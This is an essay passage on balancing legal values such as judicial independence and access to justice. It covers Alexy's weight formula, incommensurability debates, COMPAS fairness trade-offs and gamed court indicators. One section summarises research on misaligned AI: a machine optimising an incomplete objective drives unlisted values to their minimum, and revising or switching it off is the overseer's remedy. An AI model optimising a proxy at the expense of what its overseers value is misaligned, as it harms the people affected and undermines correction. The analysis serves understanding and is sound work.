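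Alexy takes his examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking are serious. With the other terms equal, his formula gives 1/4. The court called the outcome obvious.

A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It thought "born Murderer" was at most a moderate attack on the officer, because the magazine had given other people similar joke titles. This gives 4/2 = 2, so free expression prevailed. "Cripple" was a serious attack, which gives 4/4 = 1, and the court let the damages for that word stand.

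The numbers double at each grade because Alexy thinks a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference gets worse. His finer scale has nine grades, from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would be the gravest interference for the most trivial reason, so the formula gives 256. If the grades were 1 to 9 and the formula used subtraction instead of division, the result would be 8.

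Because each grade is double the one below and the terms are multiplied, the formula also sets exchange rates between them. One step up in seriousness exactly cancels one step down in abstract weight or reliability. On Alexy's scale, a serious interference with a principle of low abstract weight ties with a moderate interference with a principle of moderate weight, since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the moderate interference would prevail by 4 to 3. When only the seriousness of the two interferences differs, the choice of numbers doesn't matter, because serious outweighs moderate on any scale. When the other terms differ too, the result can depend on numbers that the words "light", "moderate" and "serious" don't determine. Thomas Riehm has criticised the formula partly because the construction of its scale is not transparent.

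### Grading the temporary sheriffs

An adviser could have applied the formula to Scotland's temporary sheriffs in 1999. Using judges who depended on ministers restricted judicial independence but served access to justice. Both principles come from the same sentence of the European Convention, so the adviser could have given them equal abstract weights. If the adviser also treated all the facts as certain, the result would depend only on how serious the interference with each principle was.

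| Interference with independence | Harm to access without temporary sheriffs | Result | Which principle prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | 2 | Independence |
| Serious (4) | Serious (4) | 1 | Neither |
| Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 1 | Neither |
| Moderate (2) | Serious (4) | 1/2 | Access |

A critic of the system would choose the grades in the top row, because a judge whom a minister can dismiss at will has almost no security, and the government could reduce the delays by appointing permanent sheriffs. A defender would choose the bottom row, because ministers hadn't dismissed anyone for years, and losing the judges for a quarter of court days would leave some people waiting a very long time for a trial. The two accept the same facts and differ by just one step on each grade, but they reach opposite results. If the critic concedes even one step on either grade,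 the result is a stalemate and the ministers' system survives.

The other terms leave more room for argument. García-Yzaguirre's *Abstract Weight Revisited* treats abstract weight as a priority between principles that does not depend on the case but can be overridden. The critic could argue that independence has such a priority because people rely on independent courts to protect their other rights. The defender could answer that no one had shown that a temporary sheriff's insecurity affected any verdict, and lower the reliability of the critic's assumptions to 1/2, which would turn the result in the top row into a stalemate. But if Lord Prosser was right that even the judge may be unable to tell whether dependence affects his work, the reliability term will tend to favour access, because delay is much easier to observe than improper influence.

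This sensitivity isn't limited to the sheriffs' case. Six terms with three grades each can be combined in 729 ways. Of these, 141 are stalemates, and another 252 can become stalemates if a single grade changes by one step. Real cases won't be spread evenly over the combinations, and many are as clear as the tobacco warnings, but the cases people argue about are probably the close ones.

The judges in the Scottish case asked whether a temporary sheriff was independent, rather than weighing values in this way. Once they concluded that he wasn't, the usefulness of temporary sheriffs couldn't justify the system.

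### A structure for argument

Alexy would accept that his formula gives different results for people who grade a case differently. In his view, its real premises are judgments, and the numbers only illustrate how those judgments fit together. He compares it to a deduction. If murderers must be imprisoned for life, a treacherous killing is murder, and a person has killed treacherously, then that person must be imprisoned for life. Logic can't prove that the killing was treacherous, but it can show that the prosecution has to prove it.

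The formula is useful in the same way. It lets the critic and the defender of the temporary sheriffs see that they disagree about two grades and ask each other for reasons, when otherwise each might just announce that the balance favoured their side. *On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article about balancing, distinguishes a moderate thesis about the rationality of balancing from both radical scepticism and radical optimism. Alexy's claims are moderate, since he says only that rational judgments about these grades are possible in at least some cases. He also thinks that interference with a right can't be measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and that even telling light from serious interference is often hard. By that standard, the scores of 0.9 and 0.2 in the three-design example are far more precise than any lawyer could justify.

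This defence succeeds, but it gives up what a designer would need from the formula, because a machine's specification has to produce the grades as well as combine them. People can agree on which pixels in a photograph belong to a car before anyone calculates a score. The dispute over the temporary sheriffs, however, was almost entirely about which grades to choose, and the arithmetic that followed was trivial.

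### Lines and rocks

Some critics think that no choice of grades or weights could be correct because the values being weighed are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for measuring them.

US judges know the idea from Bendix Autolite v Midwesco (1988), which concerned an Ohio law that gave people longer to sue certain companies from outside the state. The Supreme Court weighed Ohio's interest against the law's burden on trade between states. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but objected to the method. In a passage reproduced in *Scalia on Balancing Tests* (2009), he compared this to deciding "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

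Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated the comparison in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which pork producers challenged a California law on the treatment of pigs. He thought judges had no way to weigh economic costs to some people against non-economic benefits to others. Only three of the nine justices took that view. Dorf on Law's *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023) notes that Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined most of the rest of his opinion but not the part rejecting all balancing.

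Gorsuch added that the producers could take their complaint to Congress. But if the costs and benefits had nothing in common, members of Congress could compare them no better than judges can. His argument is more convincing as a claim about who should make the choice than as a claim that nobody can make it rationally.

Lines and rocks can also be compared for a purpose. Someone mooring a boat with a rope and a rock can reasonably ask whether to get a longer rope or a heavier rock, because both help to hold the boat. Alexy makes a similar reply. He grants that a magazine's insult and an award of 12,000 marks have less in common than apples and oranges, but says that a court compares their importance under the constitution. He thinks this shared point of view and a scale such as light, moderate and serious are enough to make them commensurable.

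His reply shows that the two sides can argue about the same question, but it doesn't give them a way to answer it. With the boat, they can test which arrangement holds, but there is no such test for how important a year's job security is under Article 6. People who disagree about that may also disagree about what a good court system is for.

### Ranking without a unit

Two things can still be comparable when no common unit measures them both. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability. Two things are incomparable only if they do not compare in any way. No unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to someone's well-being, but the achievement clearly contributes more.

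A machine that has to choose from a list of options needs only a complete and consistent ranking of them. A programmer can then number the options, giving better ones higher numbers. So anyone who denies that judicial independence and access to justice can share a scale has to argue that some pairs of options can't be ranked.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued for something like this, although he used "incommensurable" for what Chang calls incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes his example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would not be clearly better than the musical one.

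Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Imagine a secure court, whose judges have permanent posts and whose cases take twelve months, and a quick court, whose judges depend on ministers for renewal every year and whose cases take three months. Applied to them, the argument runs:

1. Neither court is better than the other overall.
2. The secure court would be better than it is now if its cases took one week less.
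3. Even with that improvement, it would not be better than the quick court.
4. So the two original courts are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
5. So the secure court is neither better than the quick court, nor worse, nor equally good.

Hardly anyone will deny that cutting delay by a week is an improvement if nothing else changes. Step 4 relies on the principle that equally good things can replace each other in any comparison, which is also hard to reject. The remaining claims to dispute are that neither court is better before the improvement and that neither is better after it.

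An opponent can say that we don't know which court is better. If the quick court were a little better, by an amount worth more than a week's delay, people who couldn't detect the difference might make these same judgments. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so there is no hidden fact you could have missed. She argues that once we accept that one choice can have this structure, we should be open to finding it in others.

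Chang's argument fits courts less well than it fits the sorbet, because nobody is the authority on which court system is better. We also don't know many of the relevant facts, such as how many verdicts would change if judges feared for their jobs. But suppose we knew exactly how many verdicts would change and how many weeks each litigant would save. Many well-informed people would probably still hesitate between the two courts, even if the saving were a week longer or shorter.

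If the argument is sound, no single numerical score can represent these judgments, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If both courts scored 0.55, shortening the secure court's delay by a week would raise its score and rank it first, whether the scores were weighted sums or products. Alexy's three grades come closer to people's actual judgments, because a week would rarely change a moderate delay into a light one, so a stalemate would usually remain a stalemate.

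### Parity or vagueness

Raz concluded from such cases that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, but that besides being better than, worse than or equal to another option, an option can be on a par with it. Two options are on a par if they differ in value but the difference doesn't favour either one. This tends to happen when they are in roughly the same range of value overall but good in very different ways.

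Chang's reason for thinking such options comparable can also be explained using the courts. If the secure court's cases took fifty years, it would be clearly worse than the quick court, so the two would be comparable. Suppose the wait then fell a week at a time until it was twelve months. She thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the courts must still be comparable at the end, even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

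This reasoning resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a false conclusion. The resemblance may suggest that hard comparisons are just vague ones. John Broome defends this view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. He asks us to compare a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those near the purple end are definitely not, but for some in between it is unclear. We could make "redder" precise in several ways, each drawing the line at a different colour, and our use of the word doesn't determine which is correct. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. For the courts, each way of making "better" precise would correspond to a definite exchange rate between security and delay.

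Broome once supported the vagueness view with a general principle about comparisons, but he now accepts Luke Elson's counterexample to that principle. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view, without using the principle. Broome relies more on the fact that the strength of a case comes in degrees. If the quick court's delay fell from three months to two, the case for it would get stronger, even if the court still wasn't definitely better. This is easier to explain if more of the possible exchange rates then favour the quick court than if the court is definitely neither better nor worse at both delays.

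Ruth Chang objects in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that we can settle vague cases by stipulation. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if you can't decide between careers in banking and interior design, declaring that banking is better doesn't settle which is better. A legislature that fixed the value of a month's delay would seem to face the same problem, since people could still ask whether that value was right.

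Her objection has some force, but people also go on arguing after a legislature makes an ordinary vague term precise. "Adult" is vague, and most countries draw the line at 18, but some people think it should be 16. They may think a line at 16 would have better effects, without believing that adulthood really begins at an exact age. If a value for delay were fixed, some of the argument that followed could likewise be about its effects.

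The two views differ more sharply about a series of choices. Suppose a government has the secure court and turns down the quick court with a three-month wait. A year later it changes its mind and adopts the same quick court, but with a four-month wait. Each decision looks acceptable by itself, yet the country now has a worse court than the one it turned down. Broome concludes that the government definitely made a mistake, though there may be no answer as to which decision was wrong, because on any precise exchange rate either the three-month court was better than the secure one or the secure one was better than the four-month court. Chang thinks such a series can be rational, because hard choices give people room to change the direction of their lives, even if they end up with a worse option than one they turned down.

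Chang's answer suits a person changing careers better than it suits a government, because the litigants who wait the extra month made neither decision and can fairly ask what they got in return. This is also a good argument for using a formula, since a machine that applied one fixed exchange rate between the two values would never make that pair of decisions.

A designer needs to know whether anyone could discover the right rate. If the two courts are hard to compare only because we don't know enough, more research might reveal it. If Broome is right, a legislature could fix any rate within the vague range without getting anything wrong, much as an image-labelling project can decide either way about the holes in mug handles. If Chang is right, a fixed rate would determine which court the machine chooses but wouldn't make that court better. On both Broome's and Chang's views, somebody has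 to choose the rate, however much we study courts.

### Exchange rates in actual choices

Economists reply that governments already choose between such options, and that their choices imply exchange rates. A government that keeps the secure court, with its twelve-month wait, rather than the quick court, with its three-month wait, is treating the extra security as worth at least nine months of delay. If it would switch once the secure court's wait reached fifteen months, it values the security at between nine and twelve months. A government that refuses to state its rate still has one, but an unstated rate is harder to criticise and may vary between decisions without anybody noticing.

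This is a strong reply to the claim that the comparison is impossible. Alexy uses the same method when judges leave a grade unstated. Germany's constitutional court upheld the ban on cannabis, though it considered the lawmakers' factual assumptions only plausible. Suppose the harm the ban was meant to prevent was serious. The formula's denominator is then 4 × 1/2 = 2, leaving out the equal abstract weights. Since the court found the ban proportionate, the numerator can't have been more than 2. The interference with personal freedom was certain, so the court must have considered it moderate at most.

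Inferring a rate this way assumes the form of the formula. A ministry that chooses design B from the three designs isn't using any weighted sum of the adviser's scores, so an economist can't infer any weights from its choice. Someone who makes the judgments in the small-improvement argument isn't using a single exact rate either. The economist could still assign them one, but would then be correcting their judgments and would need a reason to.

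A rate inferred from a past decision also can't justify that decision. In 1994 the Scottish Secretary decided to appoint three more permanent sheriffs, without explaining why. An economist could calculate from that decision how much he was willing to pay for a little more judicial independence. A machine that used this rate would repeat his decision, along with any mistake in it.

Welfare economics offers a reason for trading one value against another at a particular rate. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that governments should judge legal policies only by their effects on people's well-being, including any satisfaction people get from living under a system they consider fair. On this view, judicial independence and access to justice are both means to well-being, so an adviser could in principle rank any two court systems by working out how well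 off everyone would be under each. Kaplow and Shavell also argue that anyone who gives fairness weight apart from its effect on well-being will in some situations have to favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

That result is uncomfortable for people who value judicial independence for its own sake, as Lord Prosser was inclined to. They could accept the discomfort, or say that a court whose judges obey the government wrongs the people before it even if nobody's life goes worse. If Kaplow and Shavell persuade them instead, the adviser still has to combine the well-being of different people into one ranking. Kaplow and Shavell's argument doesn't depend on how this is done. One could add up everybody's well-being, multiply it, or look mainly at the worst off. If the pairs of scores for designs A, B and C measured the well-being of two litigants instead of two values, adding would still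 rule out the compromise and multiplying would still select it.

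## Measuring a legal value: rival definitions and gamed indicators

The adviser who compared three designs for a court system started with scores for independence and access that everyone accepted. In practice, someone would first have to measure both values, which is difficult for two reasons. A value may have several precise definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and a number that reflects a value well can stop doing so when people start trying to raise the number.

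The conflict between definitions is clearest for fairness between groups of defendants, because researchers have proved that it exists.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Many American courts use risk scores to help decide on bail, parole or sentences. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One well-known tool, Northpointe's COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk score, and those who did reoffend were only about half as likely as their white counterparts to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

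Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, since Black and white defendants who received one reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica had counted any score above 4 as high risk. The two groups' error rates also differed considerably at a cutoff of 7, which some critics thought was better.

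So the two sides mostly agreed on the facts and defined fairness differently. Chouldechova sets out four definitions:

- Predictive parity: people with a high-risk label reoffend at the same rate in each group. This rate is the label's precision.
- Error rate balance: the label makes both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who don't.
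- Calibration: people with the same score, such as 7, reoffend at the same rate in each group.
- Statistical parity: the same share of each group gets a high-risk label. Chouldechova thinks this suits hiring or admissions better than predictions of reoffending, and leaves it aside.

A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has good reason to care about error rate balance, because without it the chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk depends on race. A judge has good reason to care about predictive parity. If a high-risk label meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and 33% for another, a judge who knew this would be tempted to treat people with the same label differently.

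### Why no score can satisfy both

Chouldechova shows that the quantities in the dispute are tied together by an equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the precision, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.

If group A has 1,000 people, half of whom will reoffend, a label with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 applies to 300 of the 500 future reoffenders. These 300 make up 60% of everyone with the label, so 500 people have it, and 200 of them won't reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 0.40.

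In group B, only 250 people out of 1,000 will reoffend. The label is given to 250 people, of whom 150 will reoffend and 100 won't. So 100 of the 750 people who won't reoffend get the label, a rate of 0.13. The label is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who won't reoffend is three times as likely to get it in group A as in group B.

A designer can make the false positive rates equal only by making something else unequal:

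| Label | Base rate | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, original | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group B, original | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Group B, changed to match A | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group A, changed to match B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Changing group B's label makes it much less reliable than group A's. Changing group A's label means missing 80% of the reoffenders in that group, compared with 40% in group B. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable wherever COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

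The imbalance matters most when the label leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose everyone with a high-risk label spends an extra 12 months in prison. With the original labels, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.2 months more than their counterparts in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability of reoffending. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted the two groups to have the same average score among people who go on to reoffend, and the same average score among people who don't.

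The proof is short. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders, with both averages the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If x is above 0, then p/(1 − p) must equal x/(1 − y) in both groups, so they have the same base rate. If x is 0, y must be 1, and the score predicts perfectly. Those are the only two ways to meet all the conditions. Meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

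Neither exception helps much with COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives COMPAS's accuracy as 65%, compared with 62% for people recruited online who read short descriptions of the defendants. Going back to human judges wouldn't help either, since the theorem covers any way of assigning scores.

### Could one definition be the right one?

One objection is that the base rates are unreliable. A risk score usually predicts rearrest, as a proxy for whether someone will commit another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even if the true ones don't. But nobody has the true rates, so a designer can't assume they are equal. The designer also has to choose between fairness in predicting arrests and fairness in predicting crimes.

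In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration could be a requirement of fairness. He imagines giving people coins with different known biases and sending each person to one of two rooms. A forecaster predicts heads for every coin more likely than not to land heads. This isn't unfair to the people in either room, but if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the forecasts can violate error rate balance and predictive parity.

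If he is right, the impossibility results are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a designer can keep calibration and drop the other conditions. His example is persuasive about coins, because nobody is to blame for their biases, but less so about defendants if one group's higher base rate comes partly from past discrimination. Calibration would then pass the effects of that discrimination on to people who won't reoffend. Deciding whether that is unfair requires a moral argument. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which of their conditions to drop.

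### Displaying a trade-off without choosing

A model can make the options much clearer even when it can't be used to determine which outcome is best. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines New York City judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial. As Winter describes, the data covered 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used their criminal records, the current charge and other facts available to the judge, and the researchers tested it on more than 100,000 further cases.

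Such a model is hard to compare fairly with a judge, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this problem by relying on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. They knew what the defendants released by lenient judges had done afterwards, so they started with that group and let the model pick which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. They then compared the crime rates.

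In the simulations, the model could reduce re-arrests and failures to appear in court by between 14.4% and 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by between 18.5% and 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also reduce both crime and racial disparities at the same time.

A city that adopted the model could therefore choose less crime, fewer people in jail or some of both. Winter calls this "transparency of options" and considers it a large democratic benefit. That seems right, because a judge who relies on intuition can't tell the public how many extra crimes a more lenient policy would cause. But once the city can no longer reduce crime or jailing without increasing the other, it has to decide how many more crimes to accept in return for jailing fewer people. The model can calculate how many more crimes each reduction in jailing would cause, but it can't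 determine which combination is best.

It also shows only what the researchers measured, so neither figure includes someone who loses a job after a week in jail. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later analysis of 758,027 New York decisions, in which the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Rambachan stressed that whether an algorithm would do better overall depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

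An adviser on court reform would like a similar list of options, showing the months of delay and the degree of judicial independence under each. Courts record delay, but independence is much harder to measure than missed court dates.

### Independence in law and in practice

The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built two indices of judicial independence in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003). One scores the legal rules for a country's highest court, including who appoints the judges and how long they may serve. The other scores what happens in practice, such as how long judges have stayed in office, whether governments have removed any early, and whether their pay has kept up with prices. In a sample of 57 countries, actual independence was associated with faster economic growth, while legal independence had no detectable effect.

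The two indices evidently measure different things. Scotland's temporary sheriffs would have scored badly on a legal index, because ministers could dismiss them at will. They might have scored fairly well on an index of practice, since ministers hadn't ended an appointment early for at least two years. The High Court thought the legal position was decisive, whereas an economist trying to predict growth would look at practice.

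Each index also has a weakness as a target. A government can raise its legal score by passing a law, whether or not it intends to respect it. Practice is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. For example, the number of judges removed over ten years could be zero both in a country where the government leaves judges alone even when they rule against it and in one where judges are too afraid to rule against it.

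*A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (2015), by the political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton, combines eight existing measures. It treats them as imperfect signs of actual independence, which nobody can observe directly. A statistical model estimates the level of independence that would best explain those signs in each country and year, with a margin of uncertainty. This is better than trusting one measure, and users can see from the margin where the evidence is thin or inconsistent.

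But combining the measures can't reveal what all of them miss. If a booking clerk quietly stops offering work to a judge who has annoyed a minister, the judge stays in office on the same daily rate, and an expert who scores the country from abroad is unlikely to hear about it. Lord Prosser worried in the Scottish case that even the judge might not know whether dependence was affecting his work, and outsiders are even less likely to know.

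### Clearance rates and disposition times

Court administrators have much better numbers for the speed of courts. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, known as CEPEJ, collects statistics for the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. Two of its main indicators are

clearance rate = cases resolved in a year / cases filed in that year × 100%

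disposition time = cases pending at the end of the year / cases resolved in that year × 365 days

A clearance rate below 100% means the queue is growing. Disposition time estimates how long a court would need to clear its queue at its current pace. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgian courts handled nearly a million cases in 2025* (2026), Belgian courts received 927,812 new cases in 2025, handled 930,786 and ended the year with 584,003 pending. These figures give a clearance rate of 100.3% and a disposition time of 229 days.

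These figures are cheap to produce and help officials see where queues are building up, but people also set them as targets. NCSC's *CourTools Measure 2*, an American guide for courts, says courts should aspire to a clearance rate of at least 100%.

Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases in a year and decides 900, so its clearance rate is 90%. It could reach 100% by deciding another 100 cases. It could also reach 100% by deciding the same 900 and turning away 100 claimants without hearing their cases, perhaps by rejecting forms with trivial mistakes. If the court started the year with 500 cases pending, turning those claimants away would also reduce its disposition time from 243 days to 203.

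It is hard to know how often courts do this deliberately, because someone turned away at the counter may never appear in the statistics. A policy can have the same effect without anyone intending to improve the figures. The fees that the UK Supreme Court struck down in 2017 reduced claims to employment tribunals by 66–70%. For example, a tribunal that had received 1,000 claims a year might then have received 320. If it decided those and 280 old ones, its clearance rate would be 188%, and an official who looked only at that rate would think the fees were very successful.

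A court can also improve its figures by choosing which cases to hear. Suppose it decides 950 simple cases a year, taking about a month over each, and puts off 50 difficult ones. At the end of the first year, its clearance rate is 95% and its disposition time is about seven weeks, but the people in the 50 postponed cases still don't know when a judge will hear them. Disposition time is estimated from totals, so it doesn't show how long any particular person has waited.

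The two indicators can also give different impressions of the same country. University of Nicosia's *EU Justice Scoreboard 2026* notes that Cyprus had one of the highest clearance rates in the EU in 2024, and the highest for disputed civil and commercial cases. But the disposition time in its administrative courts rose from about 400 days in 2023 to nearly 800. Politis' *Cyprus Justice System Still Hit by Delays Despite Reforms* (2026) also calls the length of court proceedings one of the most concerning findings for the country. A high clearance rate can coexist with long delays because a court with a huge backlog can resolve more cases than it receives and still need years to catch up.

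Neither indicator covers everything people want from access to justice. CEPEJ's (2018) provisional definition includes a good-quality decision at a reasonable cost to the person who needs it. Yet both indicators would probably improve if a court doubled its fees and halved the time its judges spend considering each case.

The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026), which uses CEPEJ data, groups its figures under efficiency, quality and independence, warns that efforts to improve one may affect another, and does not give countries an overall ranking. But some EU funding now depends on figures of this kind. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, set up in 2021, pays governments only when they reach agreed milestones and targets, about 285 of which concern the justice system or corruption. Italy, for example, agreed to cut the disposition time of its civil cases by 40% from the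 2019 level by the middle of 2026. A government can meet such a target by hiring more staff and simplifying procedures, but the payments also give it a reason to look for easier ways.

### Objectives that leave things out

Turning away claimants raises the clearance rate because the rate leaves out people who never get to file. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when leaving something out of an objective eventually does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving the world as measured by that objective.

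Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in its objective. The same formulas can describe a court system. Suppose the system's value is the sum of its scores for speed, low cost, careful decisions and independence, and its budget limits the sum of the squares of those scores to 100. A machine is told to raise only the scores for speed and low cost.

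| Stage | Speed | Low cost | Care | Independence | Machine's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. The total value also rises at first, because the courts were slow and expensive, but it ends below where it started. A minister who reviewed the project halfway through would have good reason to continue.

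Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further and score higher by using the freed resources to improve a listed one.

A minimum may be tolerable, so this doesn't yet prove that the result is bad. The main theorem adds the condition, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, under certain forms of diminishing returns, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less for the resources it uses. Under that condition, for any level of value, however low, a machine that fully optimises the objective will end up below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete objective that rewards more of each attribute it lists.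 Without the condition, the guarantee fails for at least some objectives.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for real courts. A ministry doesn't optimise nearly as hard as the machine in the theorem, and may stop near the middle of the table, where the incomplete objective has done some good. A capable AI system running a court's timetable would be more likely to go further.

The assumption about minimums is the most useful one for a designer, because law can change it. If ministers can't dismiss judges or cut their pay, a machine optimised for speed can't reduce judicial independence as far. A constitutional guarantee then sets a minimum for independence, even though nobody managed to include independence in the objective. But the guarantee only blocks the methods its drafters thought of, and the machine would still tend to reduce independence to that minimum.

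### Adding indicators and revising them

A defender of measurement can reply that sensible officials don't rely on one indicator or a fixed set. They can track dozens, and add another when a court games one. For example, if courts start turning claimants away, the ministry can count rejected forms.

European practice partly follows this advice. UIHJ (2026), an international association of bailiffs, reports that CEPEJ now evaluates court systems every year instead of every two years. According to CEPEJ's February *Meeting Report* (2026), its working group wanted to rename the "Appeal Rate" so that nobody would take it as a measure of judges' performance. This is sensible because a judge who feared appeals might avoid decisions that powerful litigants would challenge. The May report mentions plans for an indicator of the quality of justice.

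Adding indicators makes gaming harder. The court that turned away 100 claimants improved both its clearance rate and its disposition time, but turning them away could not have improved a reliable count of rejected claims. However, the theorem applies to any objective that omits something people value, and a longer list may still leave something out. If a machine has to maximise all the indicators, someone must combine them, which brings back the problem of choosing weights or another formula.

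Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell test the case for frequent revision by letting the person check the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine may sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. No fixed interval is short enough to rule out a loss, so the only safe choice is to switch the machine off immediately.

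The result is much better if the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to improve the listed ones. In that case, the person should list the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the court example, a unit of budget spent on speed adds seven times as much value as one spent on independence, so speed belongs on the list. By the middle of the table, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and the person should stop the machine. Every step before that point is an improvement, as long as the world changes little between checks. If the machine can also hold the unlisted attributes constant, repeated revision can lead to the best achievable state.

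This supports the defender's reply well, and courts may meet the condition about speed better than most institutions because they usually change slowly. The European Commission's scoreboard of June 2026 relies largely on court data from 2024, which is recent enough to show a queue that has been growing for years. But it is too old to be useful when a government takes only a few weeks to change the rules for dismissing judges, or when a scheduling system adjusts its behaviour every day.

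The harder condition is that the person who revises the objective must know which attribute currently matters most. That may be reasonable for a recommendation system with a single owner, but for a court system it assumes that someone has already settled how much independence is worth. In the table, every attribute counts equally, and the machine should stop when speed reaches 5. A critic of the temporary sheriffs might count independence double, and would then want to stop the machine, on the same path, when speed reached about 3.9. Between those two points, a reviser who weights the attributes equally would see steady improvement while the critic would see the courts getting worse, however often they checked the figures.

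Revising the indicators therefore works well against practices that everybody recognises as tricks, such as rejecting forms to improve a clearance rate. It does less to settle which losses are acceptable or what deserves measuring, so the people revising the indicators have to decide that themselves. At the February meeting, CEPEJ's working group also proposed not to use the draft indicators of financial independence. Its report doesn't explain why. There may have been good technical reasons, but five of the six members listed held posts in justice ministries, which in many countries also control the courts' money.

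## Who may fix the balance: disagreement, authority and reasons

The head of an image-labelling project can decide that the hole in a mug's handle isn't part of the mug, and the annotators will follow that convention. A legislature could likewise decide how much delay justifies shortening judges' appointments by a year, and a machine could apply that figure just as easily. But people who thought the figure was wrong would still think so, and their own cases would be heard by the courts that resulted from it.

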